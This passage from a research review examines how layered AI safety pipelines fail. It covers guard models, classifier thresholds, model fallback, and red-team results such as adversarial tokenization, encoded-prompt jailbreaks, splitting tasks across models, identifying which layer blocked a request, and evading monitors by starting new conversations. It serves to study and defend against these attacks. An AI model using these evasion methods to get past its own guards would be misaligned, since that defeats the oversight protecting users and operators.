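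The guards worked far better against GPTFuzzer, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that does not exploit the mismatch. Without a guard, GPTFuzzer succeeded 61.6% of the time, about as often as MetaBreak (62.0%). With a guard, its success rate fell to between 0% and 34%. A company that tested its guard only against GPTFuzzer would have greatly overestimated how well the guard worked.

The MetaBreak rates reflect a broad definition of harm, since the test requests fall into 44 categories that include unlicensed legal advice, such as drafting a lease. An automated judge decided which answers counted as successes. Zhu and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts on their attack by hand and found that 16% of the supposed successes were failures and 20% of the supposed failures were successes.

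A less visible gap comes from how software splits text into tokens. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" is an equally valid split, and the model still understands the word. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) searched for unusual splits that would make three open models answer harmful requests without changing the text. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, Llama 3's average score for giving relevant harmful answers rose from 0.023 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1.

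The same splits also made two guards miss more requests. LlamaGuard's miss rate rose from 3.3% to 16.2% on AdvBench and from 33.3% to 55.6% on another set. ShieldGemma's rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AdvBench, but its high miss rate without the splits is a bigger problem than the increase.

Each guard in this experiment used the same tokenizer as its main model, so both layers received identical input. Geh and colleagues blame the failures on safety training. A model learns language from an enormous amount of text, which gives it some grasp of unusual splits, but its safety training uses comparatively little text, nearly all of it split in the standard way. The mismatch is between what a model understands and what its safety training covered, and it can occur in both layers. Splits chosen only to defeat the main model also made the guard perform worse, and a shared weakness of this kind makes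 both layers more likely to miss the same attack.

### Encoded requests and the cost of reading them

A main model can often decode a simple cipher that a small guard can't. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, took the idea for their attack from Ball and colleagues' theorem on fast filters. The attack encodes a known jailbreak so that a reader must decode it step by step. They tested it by hand on the web versions of four chat products, using 12 harmful requests.

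| Product and model | Plain request | Known jailbreak | Encoded jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat (R1) | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| xAI Grok (Grok 3) | 17% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral Le Chat (Magistral) | 50% | 92% | 92% |

On Gemini and DeepSeek, the jailbreak's success depended on the encoding. On Grok and Le Chat, the unencoded jailbreak already worked nearly every time, so we can learn little about encoding from those two products. Fairoze and colleagues infer that the products have input guards because the products reject plain requests and known jailbreaks. But a refusal by the model itself would look the same from outside, so it's also uncertain what the encoding defeated.

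Fairoze and colleagues therefore also tested 14 open guard set-ups directly, with 4,000 prompts for each type of attack. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, detected the encoded prompts. It averaged about 3.5 seconds per prompt, while the purpose-built guards took between 5 and 277 milliseconds. They conclude that an input guard needs roughly as much computing power as the main model to stop such attacks reliably.

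One of their results weakens that conclusion. PIGuard, a small guard that runs in 6 milliseconds, gave the prompts in cipher an average score of 0.96, far above its threshold of about 0.5. It almost certainly hadn't decoded them. A guard can detect that a message is encoded without being able to decode it, and for many products that would be enough reason to block the message or send it to a slower check. But PIGuard missed a second, wordier form of the disguise, giving it an average score of 0.26.

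*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) turns the same observation into an anomaly check that takes very little computation. A tokenizer has long tokens for common strings of letters, but encoded text contains few of those strings, so it is split into many short tokens. One 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a simple cipher, so the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1. The check flags any text whose average token length falls below a threshold of about 2.7 to 2.9 characters, depending on the tokenizer.

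Zychlinski and Kainan encoded nearly 20,000 English prompts in five common ways each and tested the check with the tokenizers of four model families. It distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy. The check adds almost no computation, because the main model has to tokenize the text anyway. For messages that are only partly encoded, they suggest applying it to a few tokens at a time.

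The reported accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. Each threshold appears to have been chosen using the same prompts on which accuracy was measured, and the paper reports no adaptive attack. A disguise written in ordinary words, like the one PIGuard missed, would probably pass. The check also detects encoding rather than harm, so a product that blocked all encoded text would refuse programmers and puzzle solvers who send it for innocent reasons.

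The check also separates encoded text from Chinese and Arabic much less clearly than from English. Zychlinski and Kainan propose using a second tokenizer, trained on English, to recognise those scripts, but they did not test encoded messages written in them.

### Languages and images

An input mismatch can arise when a small guard has learned little of a language that the main model handles well. Fairoze and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used languages with little training data, and others that drew words as pictures made of keyboard characters. They consider many of these attacks fragile and expect them to weaken as models' comprehension improves. That seems likely only if companies also improve the guards, since improving only the main model would widen the gap.

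If the main model accepts images but the guard accepts only text, the guard cannot check an image at all, even one that contains written instructions. None of these five studies of AI systems tested a guard on foreign-language requests or images, so they provide no miss rates for either.

### Giving every layer the same input

The most direct remedy for an input mismatch is to convert each input to one standard form before any layer reads it, and to give that form to both the guard and the main model. If only the guard receives it, the conversion creates a new mismatch.

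This works best where the possible forms are few and known. A service can close most of the tokenization gap by accepting only text and splitting it into tokens itself. The attack needs direct control over the tokens, so it doesn't work on products that already do this. However, developers then lose token-level access, which some of them need for further training. A service that keeps this access can convert the tokens to text and split the text again, but Geh and colleagues warn that the conversion can lose information. In Llama 3, for example, 309,862 pairs of different tokens stand for identical text. Neither measure protects an open model that attackers run on their own computers.

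Removing control tokens from users' messages is less reliable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests without a guard, it cut the attack's average success rate from 62.0% to 26.4%, about the rate for asking directly. When they replaced the control tokens with ordinary tokens that the model treats in nearly the same way, the success rate returned to about its former level. Finding these substitutes requires access to the model's internal representation of each token, so this adaptation works only against open models. Against closed models, the attack instead arranged messages through the normal programming interfaces. It succeeded on 55.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 59.1% to Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, compared with under 24% for plain requests.

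Standardising encoded text poses the same difficulty that Jana and Shmatikov described for files. Software has to interpret an input correctly before it can rewrite it in standard form, and correct interpretation was the original problem. A converter could undo a few common encodings, but attackers can invent new ones as long as the main model can follow them. None of these studies measured how often standardisation spoils harmless inputs, such as a programmer's question about control tokens.

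A guard can avoid this difficulty by using the protected system's own interpretation of the input. ClamAV, one of the scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested, unpacks a common type of compressed file with code closely related to that of the program that normally opens it, so two of their exploits failed against it. Probes, which read the main model's internal numbers, are a rough equivalent. They should help when the main model understands a disguised request, although these studies did not test them.

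Matching the guard's reading window to the main model's would remove the gap that Zhou and colleagues exploited. But a guard with a longer window costs more to run, and limiting the main model to the guard's window would make the product useless for long documents. They suggest instead that the guard add up weak signals from neighbouring pieces of the prompt. They tried this on one attack, in which three adjacent pieces each scored about 0.32, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. Subtracting a background level of 0.11 from each score and adding the remainders gives 0.63, enough to block the prompt. However, many of the successful attacks they list scored below 0.11 overall, so the new rule would still miss them.

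Checking outputs avoids many of these problems if the answer is in plain language. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack by Fairoze and colleagues. They often began to produce harmful text and then withdrew it, which suggests that an output filter had caught it. An attacker can try to disguise the answer too, but when Fairoze and colleagues had the models reply in code, Gemini gave badly distorted answers to 67% of the requests and the other three products gave no harmful answers.

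An output guard still has to check everything the user can read. Fairoze and colleagues found that DeepSeek Chat, Le Chat and Grok sometimes refused an undisguised request in the final answer but showed the forbidden material in the reasoning above it. A guard that skips reasoning text, as Amazon Bedrock's content filters do, would pass these replies. Output checks can also add false refusals, as they did in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's pipeline.

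## Comparisons of what different filters and models forbid

Two layers can receive the same text and treat it differently because their builders gave them different rules about what to block. Some of these differences are visible in the suppliers' own documents.

### Different lists of forbidden subjects

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the policy areas in which the classifiers on recent Claude models can decline a request. Four areas have names of their own, and a fifth covers the rest of the company's usage policy. Microsoft's standard filters, described earlier, grade text in four categories. The two lists hardly overlap:

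| Subject | Anthropic's classifiers | Microsoft's four graded categories |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and software exploits | Named area | None |
| Dangerous biology | Named area | None |
| Help with building competing AI models | Named area | None |
| Making the model write out its internal reasoning | Named area | None |
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | No separate areas; the general one applies where the usage policy does | One category each |

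A company that relied on Microsoft's four categories would have no filter aimed at malware and would depend on the main model's built-in refusal of malware requests. Some such gaps don't matter to the public. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms restrict help with competing models, and an independent filter supplier has no reason to copy that rule. The rule can still surprise a customer, because the classifier sometimes blocks ordinary machine-learning work.

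Categories in different filters also overlap only partly. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model of the same name, which has a child-safety category for content that sexualises, exploits or endangers minors. Microsoft's sexual-content filter would probably catch some of that content, but advice that endangered a child without involving sex, violence or self-harm would fall outside all four of Microsoft's categories.

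Researchers find it hard to compare guard models fairly. *Bielik Guard* (2026) tested four families of these models on 3,000 prompts from Polish users. Its annotators judged the prompts separately under each model's own categories, so no model lost marks for ignoring content outside its rules. This is a reasonable way to rank the models as products, but it hides mismatches between rules. A guard could get a perfect score under its own rules and still let through prompts that the company using it wants to block.

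People disagree about individual cases even when the categories are settled. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used for guard models, and agreed with the original label on only 72.5% of them. Another 15.2% were labeled safe but judged harmful, and 12.3% were labeled harmful but judged safe. A guard trained on those labels learns the dataset's judgment in each disputed case. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its own apparent errors to dubious labels, though a guard's developers have an interest in that explanation.

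### Identical text, different verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million English sentences through seven systems to measure how much they disagreed about hate speech. Three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The other four were general-purpose models, all since superseded, which the researchers prompted to rate each sentence. The sentences came from templates that attached a phrase to one of 125 groups of people. About 958,500 were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral.

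On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Google's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. The systems might still block the same sentences, because each has its own scale and threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40.

The positive sentences give clearer evidence. Mistral's service scored favourable statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03, so Mistral's would flag these sentences and OpenAI's would pass them. Mistral's service seems to react mainly to the group named, and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence. Either rule is defensible, but a company that used both services together would be applying both rules.

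The systems disagreed more about some targets than others. They agreed fairly closely on sentences containing the most severe slurs, but for sentences attacking "woke people", the average score was 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's. Templates can't reproduce the coded language of real abuse, so the study provides little evidence of how the systems compare on it. Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so their results show each model's default rule. A model might behave quite differently if given a written policy.

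Partial answers are another source of disagreement. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, compared the verdicts of GPT-5.2 with those of WildGuard, a much smaller guard model. The verdicts matched on 98.3% of 1,175 single exchanges. On 290 exchanges from longer attacks, they matched only 62.1% of the time when GPT-5.2's verdict counted as "unsafe" only if the tested model had fully complied. Counting partial compliance as unsafe too raised agreement to 77.9%, so much of the disagreement was about whether a partial answer breaks the rules. The two classifiers may also have received different text in the longer attacks, which could explain some of the remaining disagreement.

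### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Layers with identical categories can still apply different rules in practice if their builders set the thresholds on different text. Suppose a guard's scores for the harmless prompts in its builder's test set follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.645, the guard wrongly refuses 5% of these prompts. If the customers' harmless prompts score one unit higher on average, with the same spread, it will refuse 26% of them. With a threshold set to refuse 1% of the test prompts, it would refuse about 9% of the customers' prompts, which is a larger proportional increase.

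The guard may be no worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the harmful prompts also score one unit higher, the ranking stays the same, and a test that measures only ranking will not detect the problem.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect, mostly in detectors that use the main model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. A detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on which of four main models it monitored. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

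Resetting the threshold on real prompts removed most of the false alarms, but the detectors then caught far fewer jailbreaks. With Llama 2 as the main model, MTK's false-alarm rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate across twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one type, detection was 11.4% at the new threshold but would have been 100% at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. A small adjustment by the team that runs the filter can therefore let many more jailbreaks through without anyone else in the pipeline knowing.

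Other tests found the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, though these were harder to judge because they were counterparts to harmful prompts. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an AI-agent guard that compares texts for similarity. The guard's thresholds had produced no false alarms on the calibration texts, but when the request templates and source formats changed, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

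A threshold can also end up too lenient. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a threshold based only on harmless text caught 3% of one set of jailbreaks after the harmless text changed, while the best available threshold would have caught 25%.

An update to the main model can have this effect even if users' prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 test cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The standard measure of ranking, which runs from 0 to 1, never moved by more than 0.0058, so a company that monitored only this measure would have missed these changes.

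Shire and Kim found that scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold restored the target rate in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. This repair needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must be protected from tampering. When well-chosen harmful prompts made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt set, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The repair also depends on the filter's supplier learning that the model has changed.

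### Products that switch between models

A product can have several main models. Software can choose a model for each message (routing) or send a request to another model when the first one fails or declines (fallback). Either can change which rules apply in the middle of a conversation.

Anthropic intends refusals to differ between its models. It sets safeguards for each model and policy area according to the model's capability, so a weaker model may answer requests that are blocked on a stronger one, presumably because it gives an attacker less help. When a classifier declines a request, the customer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model, and can have Anthropic's service do this automatically. The refusal stands in policy areas that have no recommended fallback, including requests for the model's internal reasoning.

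Only a block by the classifier triggers the switch to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the main model can also decline requests for its own policy reasons, and both kinds of refusal reach the customer's software under the same general label. The second model may therefore answer a request that the classifier blocked, but a request that the main model declined stays refused unless the customer's software retries it.

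After a request triggers a switch to the fallback model, Anthropic's service normally sends later messages in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. A user who asks one borderline question may therefore get different safeguards for the messages that follow.

Sibling models can differ greatly in what they forbid. Claude Fable 5 has these classifiers and Claude Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. AWS warns customers in *Claude Fable 5.1* that the model refuses at "materially higher" rates than previous Claude models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve models and attributed systematic differences between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on biology mainly to a classifier on Opus.

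Anyone testing a model has to know whether fallback is on. Testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets users name up to three fallback models. With fallback on, a test measures the combination of models, which could look safer or more dangerous than the first model alone.

Independent gateways, which pass requests on to many companies' models, can be less selective. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that by default any error, including a moderation flag, downtime or a rate limit, can send a request to the next model on the customer's list. Its example lists a Claude model first and a 13-billion-parameter model from another developer second. This creates a hand-off mismatch on top of the rule mismatch, because the gateway treats a correct block as a fault. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a similar gateway with a separate fallback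 type for content-policy errors, so a company can at least treat blocked requests differently from outages.

OpenAI has used routing in the opposite direction. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was moving sensitive or emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model separately for each message and that the switch was temporary. Switching to a more careful model makes sense for a distressed user, and switching to a less capable one may make sense for a question about malware. Problems are more likely when a gateway switches models for neither of these reasons.

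*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model responded unsafely to 509 of them, but all seven did so for only 18. For each of the other 491, at least one model responded safely. Software that kept trying models until one answered could lose much of that protection. The test didn't include this kind of fallback. With these responses, the software could let through unsafe answers to at most 509 prompts, and the actual number would depend on the order of the models and on which responses triggered a retry.

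### Combining models that each seem safe

An attacker can also do the switching, by using separate, unconnected services. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this by pairing a capable model that refused malicious requests with a weaker model that often complied but did the work badly. They reasoned that many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless by itself with an easy part that is harmful.

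The main experiment used 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged whether each result met both conditions. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of the tasks and Llama 2 70B on 2%, but together they succeeded on 43%. As a control, Jones and colleagues had each model do both parts of the work itself. Llama's rate rose only to 3.3% and Opus's stayed at zero, so most of the increase came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task.

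Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4%. A language model wrote the programming questions and another graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. All the models are now old. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both strong and weak models improved, and in their experiment the stronger models generally made more successful pairs.

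No safety layer malfunctioned in this experiment. Opus answered harmless requests, as its rules allowed, so tightening the rules would mostly have blocked ordinary programmers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which cites the experiment, is among the later work on the wider problem of attackers who hide their purpose from any single check. Wang and colleagues describe guards that judge a whole session instead of a single message. These may recognise a harmful task that a user splits up within one service, but they can't detect what the same user does with another company's model.

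The experiment also complicates the case for falling back to a weaker model, because a model that is harmless by itself may be more useful to an attacker who already has a stronger model's work. But Anthropic's fallback models have their own safeguards, so the compliant models in the experiment don't represent them well.

### One policy or several

Fasching and Lelkes want the industry to develop consistent standards, because a platform's choice of supplier currently determines how well the platform protects each group. A shared policy would also remove gaps that exist only because one team assumed another had covered a subject, and it would let the company point to one rule when a user complained about a refusal.

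If every layer followed the same policy, they would all share its mistakes, and none of them would catch a harmful subject that the policy's writers overlooked. A second policy, written separately, might cover that subject, but it would also cause more false refusals. Its writers would probably still overlook many of the same subjects, because policy writers follow the same laws and news stories.

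Uniform rules also work poorly when models differ in capability, because a rule strict enough for the strongest model would make a weak one refuse questions it could safely answer.

Two guards can apply the same policy, such as a shared definition of self-harm, and still detect violations differently. One might check the question and the other the answer, or they might use different methods and training data. They would then disagree mainly when one of them was wrong, and those disagreements make a second layer useful. Someone would still have to look separately for gaps in the policy itself.

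Guard models that take their rules from the customer make this arrangement more practical. GLiGuard receives a schema, which lists the labels to apply, along with the text to judge. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a related approach. Its developers generate training examples from a written set of principles and divide each harm into fine subcategories, which a company can match to its own rules. The training data include harmless prompts that differ from a forbidden one only in intent, to teach the guard where each boundary lies.

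With a guard of this kind, the pharmacy from the earlier example could have a rule that sends questions about prescription doses to a pharmacist. It could use the same wording for the guards on questions and answers, and change both on the same day. That seems a better compromise than a single industry-wide policy or a collection of suppliers' defaults, but it depends on how faithfully the guard applies rules that weren't in its training data. High scores on public benchmarks don't establish this, because benchmark labels reflect somebody else's policy. The pharmacy would also need to recheck its threshold after each rule change, since new rules may shift the scores of harmless questions too.

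A guard that the pharmacy controls cannot override the cloud provider's self-harm filter, which could still block a question that the pharmacy's policy permits.

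## Tests of whole pipelines under attack

An attacker who fools one layer still fails if another layer stops the same request. Researchers therefore have to attack the whole pipeline and count the harmful answers that reach the user to measure how well the layers protect together. McKenzie and colleagues built an open pipeline for this purpose, modelled on the closed ones that companies run.

### A pipeline built to be attacked

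The main model was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, placed between an input guard and an output guard. McKenzie and colleagues tried six guard models, using the same one in both positions each time. Four were purpose-built filters: WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two generations of Llama Guard. The other two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which the researchers prompted with a few worked examples to classify texts as dangerous or not.

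The researchers set the two thresholds in each pipeline together, so that the pair refused at most 15% of 4,000 harmless queries and each guard was responsible for a roughly equal share. Companies that tune their filters separately can't coordinate them like this, so the joint tuning favoured the defender, as did the high refusal rate.

The harmful requests came from two test sets. StrongREJECT has 313, on subjects ranging from illegal goods to disinformation. ClearHarm covers only help with causing harm with weapons, and its requests leave a model no way to comply without giving dangerous information. McKenzie and colleagues began with three published attacks, none of them designed for a pipeline with guards. These are the attack success rates on ClearHarm:

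| Guard model in both positions | Persuasive rewording | Disguise as another task | Random misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are good evidence for layering. Without guards, the two stronger attacks got past the main model's built-in refusals almost every time, so nearly all the protection against them came from the guards. Every guard model made persuasive rewording less successful, and Gemma 2 stopped all three attacks.

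But the benefit varied greatly with the choice of guard. On ClearHarm, WildGuard made no difference to the second attack, but on StrongREJECT the same attack succeeded against the same pipeline only 4% of the time. A company that tested only on StrongREJECT would have thought itself nearly safe from that attack. Specialised training didn't guarantee a better guard. Gemma 2, given only written instructions, did better than ShieldGemma, which was trained from the same base model.

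Gemma 2's perfect record did not extend to StrongREJECT, where persuasive rewording still succeeded 12% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because many requests in that set have innocent uses, which makes it easier to present both the question and the answer as harmless.

The results support adding guards. But no pipeline in the experiment combined guards from different developers, so the results can't show whether two different guards would have done better than the same one used twice.

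### Taking the layers one at a time

McKenzie and colleagues then tried their own attack, STACK, which finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results in a single prompt. It obtained harmful answers to 71% of the ClearHarm requests from the Gemma 2 pipeline, which had stopped every ordinary attack on that dataset. The computing cost about $1,000, not counting earlier trial runs. When the researchers changed the main model or switched to StrongREJECT, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time.

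The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks, which the researchers selected from dozens of partial ones. This is a fair way to estimate the risk because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The pipeline still gave some protection. The best attack succeeded less often than persuasive rewording did against the unguarded model (99%), because the text that got past the guards also distracted the main model from the question. McKenzie and colleagues expect that a more careful version could reduce this interference.

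The researchers also built a stand-in pipeline whose guards were Qwen3 models with very simple instructions. They found an attack that worked on it and used that attack against the Gemma 2 pipeline, where it succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. Preparing the attack cost about $30 in computing. It needed only 40 tries per request on the real target, so a company watching for suspicious activity would have had much less to notice.

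The stand-in result has two weaknesses. To save time, the researchers chose among their prepared attacks by testing them on each of the target's guards separately, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. The attack would also have failed against an output guard that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. The experiment shows that practising on a stand-in can work, but its 33% success rate is a poor guide to how often this would work against a commercial system.

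### Disclosing which layer blocked a request

The 71% attack required knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt, but not seeing the guards' scores or inner workings. To see why this knowledge helps so much, suppose a random change to a prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three layers, independently. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to get past all three at once, which takes a million attempts on average. An attacker who knows where each attempt stopped can keep whatever works on the first layer, then work on the second and then the third, which takes about 300 attempts on average.

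In real pipelines, a change that fools one layer may make the attack fail against another. But the calculation still shows that independent layers multiply the attacker's work only if the attacker has to defeat them all together. If the attacker can defeat them one at a time, the work adds up instead, as it does for someone guessing a different password for each of thirteen servers.

McKenzie and colleagues found that commercial systems revealed which component had blocked a request. The programming interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reported this explicitly. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not, but the researchers could work it out from when a block occurred and whether it affected later requests.

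The researchers then used a looser version of their method to look for weaknesses in each layer of the Opus 4 and GPT-5 systems. Against Opus 4, the combined attack obtained answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all of them when a language model could reword the questions. Anthropic had trained the output filter to catch disguised answers, but the filter missed the disguise the researchers used. GPT-5's input filter failed to flag harmful requests in one form that the main model could read.

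GPT-5 also had a hand-off mismatch. A separate monitor correctly flagged harmful conversations, but only after the user had received the full answer. It then triggered stricter checks on what followed. The researchers avoided these checks by starting new conversations, which OpenAI's identity checks failed to connect to the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. Both companies have since released newer models.

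Anthropic had approved these tests, an advantage that a criminal would lack. McKenzie and colleagues say that the company would otherwise have banned their account because of the number of harmful requests they sent. Their open pipeline did not include account monitoring, which is a further safety layer.

They recommend three remedies:

- **Uniform refusals.** A user should get a similar refusal whichever layer blocked the request. The main model could write the refusal even when a guard made the decision.
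- **Uniform timing.** The system should run every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it, so that a quick refusal doesn't identify the first layer.
- **Guard models unlike public ones.** A developer should not release its guard models or close relatives of them, or offer them as a separate moderation service. It should train them on private data or start from an unreleased model.

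McKenzie and colleagues did not measure how much any of these remedies would reduce the 71% or the 33%. Each also has a drawback. Uniform timing means paying to run the main model on requests that the input guard has already rejected. The third remedy is unavailable to a company like the pharmacy, which rents its filter from a cloud provider, because an attacker can rent the same filter and practise on it.

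If refusals looked the same whichever layer issued them, false refusals would be harder to fix. The developers of the vaccine and medical assistants described earlier could look for a remedy only because they had some idea which layer was at fault. A cloud provider can't easily tell such a developer from an attacker with an account. It could probably help developers without helping attackers much by giving verified customers a periodic summary of blocks by layer, which would be much less useful for an attack than a reason attached to every refusal.

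### From separate classifiers to one that judges the exchange

Anthropic has published attack tests for successive versions of its pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first version, from January 2025, which had an input classifier that read only the prompt and an output classifier that read only the answer. The output classifier rescored the answer with each new token so that it could stop the model partway through. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

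Anthropic designed the two classifiers to cover each other's weaknesses. An output classifier that doesn't receive the question is vulnerable to encoded answers, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up an encoding. This deliberate matching is the most ambitious of Littlewood and Strigini's three levels of effort.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would work on all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total, though the estimate could be off by a third or more. No jailbreak in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Many of the best partial results exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that happened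 to match items in the marking scheme.

Anthropic later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to see what each layer contributed. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with built-in refusal. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers. All the rates are low, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to evade the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

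This prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. For the next version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted subjects and chose the two thresholds together. This version cut the success rate of a stored set of chemical weapons attacks from 86% with built-in refusal alone to under 5%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and almost a quarter to computing costs.

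Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to the public for a week. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak against the prototype, but the output classifier had flagged the answer. The fault was in the hand-off from the classifier to the software, which let users receive up to 128 tokens after the flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues also report infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system from end to end.

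#### What each classifier missed

Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues exposed two gaps. The input classifier missed harmful requests split up within harmless-looking material, though the main model could reassemble them. The output classifier missed answers that replaced dangerous terms with innocent ones, because the substitutions could be understood only alongside the question. An attacker could exploit both gaps in one conversation, and neither classifier had enough of the conversation to detect the harm.

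These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one of the attacks and 32% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone would find one that reduced the model's capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then reads the answer as it appears, with the prompt still in context. They made it by letting the existing input classifier continue into the answer, without retraining it. Requests split into pieces often became recognisable once the main model started to put the pieces together.

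Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps. In the table, a serious hole is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The amount of computation is relative to the system with separate classifiers, which Anthropic had rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Serious holes found | Holes per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
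|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The second row alone is weak evidence, because the first row's rate would have produced only about four serious holes in 226,000 attempts. The evidence is stronger when the three systems that judge the whole exchange are combined. They had eight holes in 993,000 attempts, while the first row's rate would predict about 19. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and raised the rewards between tests. Refusals of real traffic also fell by about half when the exchange classifier replaced the separate pair. Reading the question and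 answer together seems to have reduced both missed attacks and mistaken refusals.

Part of the saving in compute came from running only a lightweight check on most traffic. In the third system, the small classifier passed about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. In the fourth, a probe passed on about 5.5%. Much of the third system's saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from the two-stage design. According to Anthropic, the final system requires about 1% extra compute.

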